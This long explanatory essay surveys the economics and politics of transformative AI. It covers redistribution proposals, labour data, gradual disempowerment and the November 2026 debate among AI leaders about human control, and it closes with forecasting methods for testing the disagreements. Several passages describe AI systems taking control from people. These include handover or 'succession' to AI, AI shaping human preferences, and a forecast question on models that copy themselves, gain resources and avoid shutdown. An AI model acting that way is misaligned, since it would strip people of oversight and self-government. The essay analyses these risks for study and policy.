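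In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel similarly expect wealth inequality to grow without limit if robots can replace all labour and governments redistribute little, because those who save most and invest best keep getting richer relative to everyone else. If two heirs start with equal fortunes that earn 15% a year, and one reinvests everything while the other spends enough to bring growth down to 10%, the first will be about nine times as rich after 50 years.

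Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, accepts Trammell and Patel's arithmetic but considers several of their assumptions implausible. They take for granted that humans will still own most capital, will invest sensibly when AI is much cleverer than they are, and will have their property rights respected indefinitely. Zvi expects that if AIs could own property, they would end up with all of it. He thinks people who save hard now to be rich after AGI may be relying on legal rights that won't last.

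### How cheap redistribution would be

In *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, the welfare-policy writer Matt Bruenig (2026) argues that governments already know how to support people who don't work. At any given time, most Americans have no job, because they are children, retired, caring for someone or out of work. Public programmes support many of them, and a more productive economy could afford to support more.

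The worked example supports his claim in the long run. By year 20, a 4% tax on income from computing power would raise enough to pay everyone an amount equal to their wages. The same payments would require a 24% tax in year 10, and at the start they would require a 150% tax, which is impossible. Redistribution becomes cheap only after years of rapid growth, and the first people to lose their jobs would need help before then.

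The tax system would also have to change, because a falling labour share erodes the traditional tax base (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). In the example, a 30% tax on wages raises 18% of output at the start and about 1% in year 20. Governments would have to tax capital instead, which can discourage investment. Korinek and Lockwood therefore distinguish the normal return, the minimum an investor needs, from *economic rent*, anything above it. If a company would build a data centre for an 8% return and earns 20%, a tax on the other 12 points would not have stopped it from building.

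A basic income would also have to grow with the economy. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that a fixed payment soon becomes irrelevant in a growing economy, and suggests linking it to total output, disposable income or capital. In the paper's example, a fixed payment that starts at 20% of output would fall to 1.3% in year 20.

Basic income also may not stop firms from automating too much. Each firm that replaces its staff keeps the savings but shares the loss of those workers' spending with other firms. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models this and finds that the resulting automation leaves both workers and firms worse off. In the model, basic income and a tax on capital income don't correct the problem because they don't change a firm's reasons for automating. Retraining and giving workers shares help in part, and a tax on automation corrects it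 fully. The problem would be smaller if the owners of AI spent or invested most of what workers lost.

### What the proposals depend on politically

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho compare ways of sharing the gains but set aside how governments would raise the money. Who pays and whether recipients own anything matter a great deal politically, though.

Musk wants a "universal high income" paid in regular cheques from the federal government. Sam Altman supports something similar, according to Semafor. His company, OpenAI, has proposed shared ownership through a public wealth fund, described in Futurism's *OpenAI Says Not to Worry About UBI, Because It Has Another Idea*. The fund would invest in AI companies and firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. Futurism objects that people's welfare would then depend on the stock market, and would prefer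 guaranteed healthcare, food and housing. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, proposes an "AI dividend" funded by a tax on AI use and by government stakes in the leading companies. Payments would begin automatically when certain economic conditions were met.

| Proposal | What people would receive | What has to go right politically |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's universal high income | Regular federal payments | Each new Congress keeps paying people whose work the economy may no longer need |
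| OpenAI's public wealth fund | A stake in AI-driven growth | Governments and companies agree on how to pay for the fund, and later governments leave it alone |
| Bores's AI dividend | Payments triggered by economic conditions | Congress acts early, against companies that would have to pay the tax |

Ownership may be harder to take away than a yearly payment, but a public fund still belongs to the state, which can change the law on who benefits. The fund would also have to be very large. Bourne estimates that paying every American $1,000 a month would cost $3.7 trillion a year, about half the federal budget. A fund that paid out 4% of its value annually would need $92.5 trillion to cover this, about three times the combined value that Amodei imagines for AI companies and their suppliers. Either the fund would have to own much more than the AI industry, or returns would have to be far higher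 than usual.

The voluntary offers so far are much smaller. Mint's *Safety net cue* reports that Anthropic has committed 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund and that Musk intends to give every American child a single SpaceX share. Amodei says Anthropic is also putting $200 million into research on promising policies.

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), an essay for the DeepMind Institute, assesses eleven policies by how far each would protect people's welfare, give them agency and strengthen democracy, how feasible it is, and whether it would hold up in different scenarios. Jacobs and Imas treat public influence as something policy has to protect, whereas Musk's proposal relies on it. But they also believe society has the capacity and tools to shape the outcome, which Drago and Laine fear it will lose.

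A separate Google DeepMind paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, used an automated system of several AI agents to assess 24 measures. It recommends a phased approach built around a negative income tax, which pays people on low incomes and reduces the payment as they earn more. With a guarantee of $12,000 and a reduction of 50 cents for each dollar earned, someone earning $10,000 would receive $7,000, and someone earning $24,000 would receive nothing. While most people still have jobs, this costs much less than a basic income, which pays everybody. If few people had jobs, it would cost almost as much.

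Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) also favour policies that would work in several scenarios, because the economic effects of AI are uncertain. Andy Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that AI companies can design the settlement in advance. In an article excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026), he argues that people usually force such settlements on the powerful after being hurt themselves. He expects a populist backlash if unemployment rises by two percentage points, or about 3.4 million Americans, and the public blames AI. Until then, he thinks, the companies should concentrate on measuring how AI affects jobs.

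Hall's argument conflicts with the intelligence curse argument over when AI will displace workers. People who lose their jobs while the economy still needs most workers can strike and vote, and may win a lasting settlement. If AI displaced people only after it could do nearly everything, they would have much less bargaining power.

### Jobs and unemployment so far

In May 2025 Amodei forecast that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The American rate fell to 4% in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025 (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%*, 2026). In a labour force of 170.5 million, reaching 10% by May 2030, the end of his forecast period, would take about 10 million more unemployed people, or around 240,000 a month. Reaching 20% would take about 650,000 a month.

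The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* notes that the labour force shrank by about a million in a year, and that the monthly figures don't show why. Economists point to retirement and tighter immigration as reasons for the decline. Counting the 5.5 million people who want a job but are outside the labour force would raise the rate only to about 7%, and their number fell in November.

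Hiring has been weak, but AI is not an obvious cause. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, with losses at hotels, restaurants, warehouses and government agencies. Factories and construction firms added jobs, partly because of investment in AI. So far this year, employers have added about 70,000 jobs a month, compared with 9,700 in 2025. Samuel Tombs of Pantheon Macroeconomics expects them to add 50,000 a month in early 2027, because of higher interest rates and because companies are using AI to do more of the work.

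The clearest sign of an effect is among young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found in their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, that employment of 22–25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This fits Amodei's prediction that entry-level office jobs would go first. Anthropic's early research, which Bourne cites, found slower hiring of young workers but no rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations. Both findings would make sense if firms were keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners, since someone who never gets a first job as a programmer may not count as an unemployed programmer.

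The cause is still disputed, because AI spread at a bad time for anyone looking for a first job. American employers added 491,000 jobs a month during the hiring surge of 2021–2022, then 166,000 a month in 2023 and 2024, and almost none in 2025, when uncertainty over trade policy discouraged them. Beginners suffer most when firms stop hiring. A general slump alone would not explain a gap between occupations exposed to AI and others, but software companies might have hired more than most during the surge and cut back more afterwards. AI may well have contributed to the gap, but the evidence doesn't show how much of it would exist without AI.

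Daron Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity is among the lowest, but he thinks AI will likely displace 10% of jobs within a decade, according to Guggenheim (2026) in *AI & Tech Brief*. That is about 1% of jobs each year, and unemployment would rise by less if displaced workers found other jobs. His two forecasts are compatible because if AI does a $20 task for $19, the worker can lose the whole $20 while the economy gains only $1.

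## Whether humans keep control of institutions

Government transfers could replace lost wages, but only if citizens can still make the government pay them. People disagree about whether citizens would have that power, and more broadly about who, or what, would make decisions once AI does most of the work. Even people who agree about AI's abilities and about economic growth can disagree on these questions.

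People could lose control in two ways. They might hand decisions to AI on purpose because it decides better than they do. Or they might lose influence bit by bit, through separate choices by firms and governments that each seem sensible at the time. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues, argues that the second could happen.

### How influence could drain away

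The argument starts from the premise that states, firms and cultures serve people because people have leverage over them: they can refuse to take part. A state needs tax revenue, much of it from wages. It also needs officials and soldiers who will carry out orders, and enough consent to avoid strikes and revolts. A firm needs staff and customers. A culture, meaning the ideas, customs and stories that a society passes on, lasts only if people adopt it.

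AI could replace each kind of human participation in institutions. A government could tax computing power instead of wages and police a city with machines that never refuse an order. A firm could automate its jobs and sell mainly to other automated firms. AI systems could write most of the news, songs and advice. Institutions would then no longer need people, although they might still treat them well.

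Competition could lead people to give up control of companies. In OpenAI's essay *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, gives his own views. He imagines a company whose AI does research, negotiates contracts and allocates capital better than people can, even people who use AI themselves. If human involvement only slows the company down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to step back. If that happened throughout the world economy, Ball argues, markets might serve machines' demands as much as people's.

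The speed of this drift would depend on how fast the economy grows. Suppose two firms start at the same size, and keeping people in charge cuts one firm's growth rate by a fifth. In an ordinary economy, the human-run firm might grow by 4% a year and the other by 5%, and after 20 years the human-run firm would still have 45% of their combined business. If they grew by 24% and 30% instead, it would have 28% after 20 years and 9% after 50. So people who expect explosive growth have more reason to worry about control. But a law that made both firms keep people in charge would remove the gap.

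The final step in the argument is that the three systems weaken one another. At present, voters can make a government regulate a firm, and a newspaper can expose both. An automated firm might lobby for laws that suit it, and a government that depends on its taxes would have reason to agree. Voters might form their opinions with help from AI run by the same firm. Researchers have begun to study the cultural part. At a 2025 workshop described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Tianyi Alex Qiu of Peking University presented empirical work on "culture lock-in", in which AI's output influences what people produce and the resulting feedback entrenches a belief or practice.

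Drago and Laine's intelligence curse also relies on the premise that institutions serve people because the institutions need them. This premise is only partly true. Most retired people do no paid work, yet rich democracies protect them well, partly because they vote. A defender of the argument can reply that these countries still depend on most other adults. There has never been a modern state that needed almost nobody, so historical evidence can't confirm the argument or rule it out.

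### Giving AI orders and redesigning institutions

If AI reliably does what people tell it, people may not need the leverage they relied on in the past. Shareholders could order a company's AI to consult them before any major decision, and voters could elect a government that gives its AI similar instructions. Ordinary people might even gain influence, since a citizen could have an AI assistant read every bill and warn her about the ones that would harm her.

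One concern is that solving the technical problem of alignment could worsen the political problem of restraining whoever controls the AI. Perfectly obedient machines would follow an order to fire on a crowd, which human soldiers sometimes refuse to do.

People also have to understand what they are approving. OpenAI accepts this in "People must remain in control of the future", an essay by Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. They argue, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, that even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond human control if it is far beyond human understanding. A minister's signature on an AI's plan would be a weak check if she could not follow the plan.

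Kulveit adds that AI could influence what people want. He compares adults dealing with far more capable systems to a five-year-old dealing with her parents. The child has preferences, but her parents can often change them without deceiving her, just by explaining consequences or showing her something new. Likewise, an AI might carry out every instruction faithfully while shaping the opinions behind those instructions.

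Others would redesign institutions. At the workshop, Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation discussed AI delegates and new ways to coordinate large numbers of people. Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute argued that developers should align AI together with the institutions that use it. Ball instead argues in *Iron Makes Iron* that people should keep control of AI companies and other institutions "not just in name but in actual fact", and supports laws to enforce this worldwide.

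Laws would have to be worldwide because a national rule removes the cost difference only between firms in the same country. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, argued in work with Allan Dafoe that technological competition sometimes pushes states to reduce their own citizens' protections. Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI replied with a model from evolutionary game theory. He argued that when only two states compete, there can be an equilibrium in which both keep looking after their citizens. This is a useful counterexample to the claim that competition must erode welfare, but real states may never reach that equilibrium, and they compete with more than one rival.

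People can redesign institutions most easily while those institutions still depend on them. The software company that let AI do most of its code review had delegated a great deal, but its managers could bring back human reviewers the next day. Delegation becomes disempowerment when people can no longer reverse it, either because nobody has the skills to do the work or because the institution can ignore their objections.

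### Kulveit's criticism of economic models

In February 2026 Kulveit argued that most economic models of a world with AGI change a few parameters but keep the structure of today's economy. A model reduces the world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations, and he thinks the maths is usually right but the hard part is choosing what to leave out. He considers most of these models irrelevant or misleading, and thinks readers would often be better off admitting that they don't know.

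He objects to several assumptions that economists rarely state.

| Assumption | Why it works today | How AI could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Only people consume | Firms' profits end up with human owners and workers | AI systems might own capital and spend it on goals of their own |
| Preferences are fairly stable and self-interested | Adults have roughly similar mental abilities | Far more capable systems could change what people want |
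| Property rights are secure | States record and enforce them | Enforcement depends on who holds power |
| Firms have clear boundaries | Coordinating inside a firm is sometimes cheaper than using a market | AI could make both much cheaper, with unpredictable results |
| Competitors are separate and countable | People and companies can't copy themselves | Developers can copy, split or merge AI systems |
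| Capital and labour are different things | Tools don't make decisions, and nobody can own workers | AI can be bought like a machine and learn like a worker |

Copying also weakens the argument from comparative advantage. A human expert leaves some work to others because she can't do two jobs at once, but the owner of an AI system can start another copy, and will hire a person only if that is cheaper. Like Amodei, Kulveit thinks human pay could then be tiny, perhaps a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage.

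He uses a calculation to illustrate the danger of ignoring big questions. If an analysis makes ten assumptions that could each reverse its result, and each has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.6% (0.6^10). This figure is correct only if the assumptions are independent, and a conclusion may survive wrong assumptions, for instance if two cancel out. The same arithmetic also weakens long arguments about disempowerment. If an argument has four steps that are each 80% likely, the chance that all four hold is 41%.

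Kulveit's examples were Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity and *Capital in the 22nd Century*. In a reply to a reader, he put the odds that their central assumptions would hold at about one in 1,000 for the first and one in 100 for the second, but didn't explain how he got either number. The first figure seems unfair, since Acemoglu's ten-year forecast does not describe a world with AGI. Kulveit said some economists avoid these mistakes, and named Anton Korinek as the main example.

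An economist who commented on the essay largely agreed and blamed academic publishing. The economist said that reviewers dislike unfamiliar models and editors avoid risk, so publishing papers on transformative AI is "a nightmare", while small changes to established models are easy to publish. The economist's own work replaces capital and labour with "hardware", which covers machines and human muscle, and "software", which covers code and human thought.

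Another reader was less convinced and asked for a model whose conclusions fail when AI systems consume goods or influence preferences, since predictions of explosive growth and a falling labour share seemed to hold even then. The reader is probably right about those two predictions. In Restrepo's model, labour's share shrinks whether people or AI systems own the computing power. His result that workers as a group earn at least as much as before is less secure, because it assumes that people can still own land, enforce contracts and trade freely. Kulveit's criticism therefore applies mainly to conclusions about how well people would live.

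Economists can also defend narrow models, and Kulveit accepts such models if economists state their limits, as Korinek and colleagues and Trammell and Ho do. The problem arises when a summary omits those limits. Economics also has tools for some of the questions these models leave out. One commenter suggested principal–agent theory, which studies how to get someone with different goals and better information to act on your behalf. Kulveit points to economic research on how parents shape children's preferences. Another commenter thought Kulveit had missed the assumption of near-perfect competition, which most models make, and said AI could concentrate market power, especially in chips.

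### Competing pictures of a good outcome

Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, organised the July 2025 workshop with colleagues to look for a stable and acceptable world after AGI. The 13 talks covered questions such as whether cooperative societies can survive ruthless competition, where wealth would accumulate, and which AI capabilities strengthen states or citizens. Afterwards, he told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that nobody had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI". He thought the best available plan was still to ask AI what to do and hope that property rights hold. He worried that holding a workshop would give the false impression that experts had the problem under control.

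This was one organiser's judgement about an invited group, and he had already co-written the case for gradual disempowerment. He also regretted not asking the speakers for precise hypotheses, and that omission may partly explain the lack of a convincing plan. The organisers scheduled a second workshop for December 2025, with a wider programme on culture, economics and governance.

Proposals for a good outcome mostly resemble one of four pictures.

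| Picture | Who has the final say | What it depends on | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rule, with AI as a tool | People | Limits on how independent or capable AI becomes | Rivals gain by loosening the limits |
| Shared rule | People and AI systems, under agreed rules | Institutions that both have reason to respect | People may become a powerless minority |
| Guardianship | AI, acting for people's benefit | AI that stays benevolent without supervision | People can't correct its mistakes |
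| Succession | AI, for its own purposes | AI whose lives or goals are worth having | Most people don't want to be replaced |

AI companies publicly support human rule more than any other outcome. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects AI to give people more capability and agency. But human rule could still leave very few people in charge. In September, Altman named both losing control to AI and the concentration of power in one person or company as dangers, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* likewise argues that no company or small group should control the economy or the basic design of society. Zvi doubts the whole approach, writing in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that he can't see how AI could remain a "mere tool" indefinitely.

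Humans and AI systems could share rule in a modest way, with AI delegates speaking for human citizens, or AI systems could have political standing of their own. The case for giving them standing depends on whether they have interests that deserve weight. According to Zvi, in *AI #197*, a paper from the Center for AI Safety calls for designing AI without any features that might support a claim to rights, which would settle the question in advance. Zvi thinks this would make AI less capable and less well aligned, and would set it against people. He would rather not build such systems.

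Supporters of guardianship often begin with self-driving cars. They argue that once statistics show a machine drives more safely, insisting on a human driver leads to avoidable deaths, and the same reasoning could extend to other decisions. At the workshop Richard Ngo suggested that very unequal beings could have a healthy relationship, as parents and children do. But children eventually take over from their parents, whereas people under an AI guardian might never catch up. Laws and neighbours also limit what parents do to their children, and it is unclear who would enforce limits on the guardian.

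Sun found that some insiders would welcome succession. Joe Carlsmith's talk raises a problem for them and for everyone else. He asked whether anyone can compete with "locusts", agents that want to use all resources to copy themselves as fast as possible. If not, the future might belong to whatever copies itself best rather than to the wise or happy minds that supporters of succession hope for.

People who think humans should govern themselves would object even to a perfect AI guardian, so no test of AI's competence would change their minds. Those who care only about results have little reason to object if the guardian really does govern better.

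### The exchange between Altman, Wang and Amodei

In November 2026 the heads of rival AI projects argued publicly about human control. Early in the month, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote on X that people should always control the future. He said this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress", according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. He opposed a future in which people do whatever tasks AI systems consider worth rewarding. He later told an audience that companies would have to guard against accidental and intentional transfers of control, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

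Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November, after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He argued that AI is already intelligent enough to surpass people in every field and lacks only know-how, experiments and technical "plumbing". He found it hard to imagine people controlling AI that improves itself without limits or is 1,000 times as capable as they are. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes his conclusion: "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI."

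Meta's Alexandr Wang thought a better future would require the whole industry to leave its "default path". The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that he did not say whether Meta was on that path. The next day he added that Mark Zuckerberg had called on all laboratories to use most of their computing power to serve customers rather than to improve AI with AI (post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang*, 2026). Such a rule might slow self-improvement, but it would not set a limit on how capable AI becomes.

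*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 25 November 2026) cited unnamed sources who said some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. It also collected past remarks by Amodei, who said in a February interview that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. But he has also said that people should stay in charge of many decisions even if AI would make them better. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps based on human values. This economy closely resembles the future that Altman rejected.

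Amodei answered on X the same day, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints in full. He called handing government to AI "a terrible idea". Supporters of autocracy have long claimed that it makes better decisions than democracy. Amodei replied that legitimacy and self-determination matter more, even if the claim is true, and he thought the same reasoning ruled out government by AI.

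Amodei separated governing from tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He wrote that automating these tasks would save many lives, but that some limits might be wise, for example on AI that builds its successors without meaningful human supervision and on deployments that destroy jobs faster than people can adapt. He didn't think other companies held very different views, since they sell similar products. He said some of their leaders were repeating slogans about human control as "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with that charge, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*.

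Amodei defended his comment that democracies might one day need fully autonomous weapons, and pointed out that Anthropic had refused to let its current models be used for them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) therefore overstates its case in saying that he did not address his previous remarks on the topic. But he said nothing about AI distributing resources. That is the hardest case for his distinction, because deciding who gets what across a whole economy is a large part of government, rather than a task like assessing one benefit claim.

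His reply also deals mainly with a deliberate handover. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every company kept his rule, because it would come from the tasks that companies give to AI. Castro (2026) observes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the industry finds it increasingly difficult to keep the two questions apart. AI development is an example. Ball reports that Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Building a model is a task, but if people stop understanding how each model makes the next one, they have also lost some control over the company.

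OpenAI's essay of 30 November came closer to a policy. It proposed limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people, which developers could relax as safety methods improve. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. The commitment is clear, but competitors would have to accept the limits too, and perplexity is an indirect measure of whether people can still supervise a system. Zvi welcomed the essay but warned that "Handover is not the plan" is not a plan. He says Anthropic has no plan either, rather than a secret plan for AI to rule.

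### What people expect and what they want

Altman, Wang and Amodei all say they want people to keep political control. They disagree more about what threatens that control and how to respond. Altman would limit AI's intelligence relative to people, while Amodei would slow development and keep it under supervision. All three have commercial reasons to present themselves as defenders of human control.

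People who predict that AI will end up in charge can disagree about whether that would be good. Elon Musk has long predicted that people will be "like pet Labradors" to superintelligent AI, which NDTV Profit reads as a warning. Ball told Mills that expecting a handover was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, and added, "People don't always think it's good. Some people do."

The policies people favour depend on both what they expect and what they value. Those who think a loss of control is likely and bad want limits on AI, even limits with serious drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor also want people to stay in charge, but they expect slow adoption to leave time for ordinary regulation, so they have less reason to accept a cap on how intelligent AI can be. Evidence about how quickly organisations hand over authority to AI could bring these two groups closer together. It would do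 little to persuade someone who thinks AI should rule, who might welcome strong evidence that people were losing control.

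## How the disagreements can be tested

Evidence does most to resolve a disagreement about the future of AI when the two sides expect different results and have said in advance what they would conclude from each. More years of slow adoption, for example, would not settle the dispute between Kokotajlo and Narayanan, because both expected it.

Psychologists have a procedure for this called *adversarial collaboration*. According to *Bioethics and the value of disagreement*, Daniel Kahneman pioneered it out of frustration with scholars who talked past each other and cited only the evidence that suited them. The opponents identify exactly where they disagree, agree on what evidence would resolve the dispute, gather it together and publish the result whichever side it favours. Forecasters can't run an experiment on the economy of 2045, so they have to look for earlier events that should change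 their expectations. For two people who disagree about the world after transformative AI, the steps are:

1. Go along the chain from capability to use, growth, income and control, and stop at the first link where their answers differ.
2. Turn whatever they agree on into a condition. If both expect AI that can do a software engineer's whole job, they forecast what happens once it exists, much as the respondents to Karger and colleagues' survey did with scenarios.
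3. Write a question with a threshold, a date and a *resolution source*, the publication that will decide the answer.
4. Write down each person's probability that the answer will be yes.
5. Write down what each person would then believe about the larger question if the answer is yes, and if it is no.
6. When the date comes, score the forecasts and check whether both people changed their views as promised.

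If two people disagree about growth only because one expects much better AI, they should test a capability. The first step prevents the common mistake of testing growth instead, which is a worse test because growth statistics arrive later and depend on many other things.

### A dispute about explosive growth

Suppose A gives explosive growth by 2045 a 60% chance and B gives it 5%. They choose as their crux whether American labour productivity (output per hour worked) will grow by more than 4% in 2030, which they will check against Bureau of Labor Statistics data. A thinks there is a 40% chance that productivity will grow that fast and, if that happened, would raise the chance of explosive growth to 85%. B thinks there is a 5% chance and would then raise the chance of explosive growth to 40%.

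These answers determine what each of them should believe if the crux fails, because

chance now = chance crux holds × chance if it holds + chance crux fails × chance if it fails

For A, 0.60 = 0.40 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.433. For B, 0.05 = 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.032.

| Chance of explosive growth by 2045 | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 60% | 5% | 55 points |
| If the crux holds | 85% | 40% | 45 points |
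| If the crux fails | 43% | 3% | 40 points |

The gap narrows either way because the person who is more surprised moves further. If productivity surges, B goes up by 35 points and A by 25. If it doesn't, A comes down by about 17 points and B by only two. But even this unusually good crux leaves them at least 40 points apart. They could add more questions, but the effects would not simply add up, because a productivity surge and a boom in robot sales would be partly the same evidence.

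The formula also shows when a forecaster's answers contradict each other. If B had given the crux a 20% chance and kept the other answer at 40%, those two answers would imply at least an 8% chance of explosive growth, more than B's 5%.

The answer to the question would be harder to dispute if it were based on a three-year average from a named edition of the statistics. Productivity can jump in a single year for reasons unrelated to technology, as it did in 2020, when the pandemic closed many low-paid service businesses. The bureau also revises its figures for years afterwards.

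### Scoring the forecasts

The usual way to score such forecasts is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

score = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average of their scores on all the questions, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

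If the crux holds, A scores (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36 and B scores 0.90. If it fails, A scores 0.16 and B scores 0.0025. Lower scores are better, so if productivity surges are rare, B does better than A most of the time but much worse when a surge occurs.

The score rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p, the score they should expect is

expected score = q × (1 − q) + (p − q)²

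The first part doesn't depend on what they report, and the second is smallest when p equals q. The formula also implies that A and B each expect to beat the other by (0.40 − 0.05)², or about 0.12.

One question is not enough to show who is the better forecaster. Even if A's 40% is right, B will get the better score 60% of the time. Suppose each of them gives the same probability as before on ten unrelated questions. If A's probabilities are right, B still gets the better total score about one time in six. If B's are right, A gets the better total only about one time in 100. They also have to answer the same questions, since a person can get an excellent score by forecasting only things that are nearly certain.

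Only part of what A and B wrote down can be scored. If the crux does not hold, no one can check B's 40% estimate of what would have followed if it had.

### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's attempt to use this method on a much larger question, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that left the world with fewer than a million people or less than $1 trillion of annual output for at least a million years.

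The organisers recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of AI causing extinction below 1% in an earlier tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk and also paid for the study, recommended many of the concerned participants.

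The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The typical sceptic worked on it for 80 hours and the typical concerned participant for 31. They debated on an online forum and in about 35 moderated one-to-one calls, in which each had to summarise the other's view and then suggest cruxes. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and chose four for about an hour's work.

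This effort changed few minds. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited the response of policymakers and the public to AI risk that spring, not the sceptics' arguments. Each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement.

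#### How the researchers rated cruxes

One of the two measures Rosenberg and colleagues used was the *value of information*, which is how much the answer to a question should change one person's belief, weighted by how likely each answer is. They calculated it with logarithms because many sceptics' estimates were tiny, and a move from 0.1% to 0.2% can matter more than one from 15% to 18%. Brier scores barely differ between tiny estimates. If an event happens, a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.998 and a forecast of 1% scores 0.980.

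Their published examples match a standard formula from information theory:

uncertainty at probability p = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The value of a question, as a percentage of the maximum, is the share of a person's uncertainty that they expect the answer to remove. For example, someone might put the risk at 20%, give a crux a 35% chance of being true, and expect to move to 28% if it is true and 15.7% if it is false. Learning the answer would remove about 2% of their uncertainty. By the same formula, the productivity crux would remove about 14% of A's uncertainty and 16% of B's.

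Real cruxes removed less uncertainty than A and B's. The best one for the concerned group as a whole removed 2.4% of the median member's uncertainty, and the best one for the sceptics removed 1.2%. When the researchers instead picked the best question for each individual, the medians rose to 5.3% and 9.5%. Most people should therefore expect a less useful crux than A and B's, mainly because A and B would both change their minds a great deal.

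The other measure, the *value of discrimination*, is how much closer two people should expect their views to be once they know the answer. The researchers calculated it for all 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The leading crux, which was the best for 49 of the pairs, was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could devise ways to copy themselves without help, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

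#### The 22.7-point gap

The middle-ranked pair for this question were a sceptic and a concerned participant, whom the researchers called Blake and Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that the crux holds | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if it holds | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if it fails | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

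If evaluators found these dangerous abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. They would come closer only if 2030 passed without such a finding. The researchers combined the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance of such a finding. The question, one of the best that 22 people could find in two months, was therefore expected to narrow the pair's 22.7-point gap by about 1.2 points, to 21.48.

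Even the published figure may be slightly too high. Weighting the two possible gaps by 22% and 78% gives 21.7 points, a reduction of only about one point. The published figure seems to come from taking the 5.35% reduction on the logarithmic scale and applying it to the gap in percentage points. The conclusion is the same with either number.

The table below compares this question with four others. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not be exactly consistent with each other. A negative number in the last column means the answer is expected to increase the typical pair's disagreement.

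| Question | Chance of yes (concerned; sceptics) | Concerned group's risk if yes; if no | Sceptics' risk if yes; if no | Disagreement closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find models that can copy themselves, gain resources and avoid shutdown by 2030 | 25%; 1% | 25%; 22.8% | 1%; 0.1% | 5.4% |
| The computing power needed for a leading result falls 100-fold within a month by 2030 | 15%; 2% | 32%; 23.1% | 0.3%; 0.1% | 1.4% |
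| American growth averages at least 4% from 2023 to 2030 | 25%; 10% | 25%; 25% | 0.1%; 0.1% | 0.1% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in some year before 2070 | 43%; 2% | 26%; 19.8% | 0.5%; 0.1% | −5.3% |
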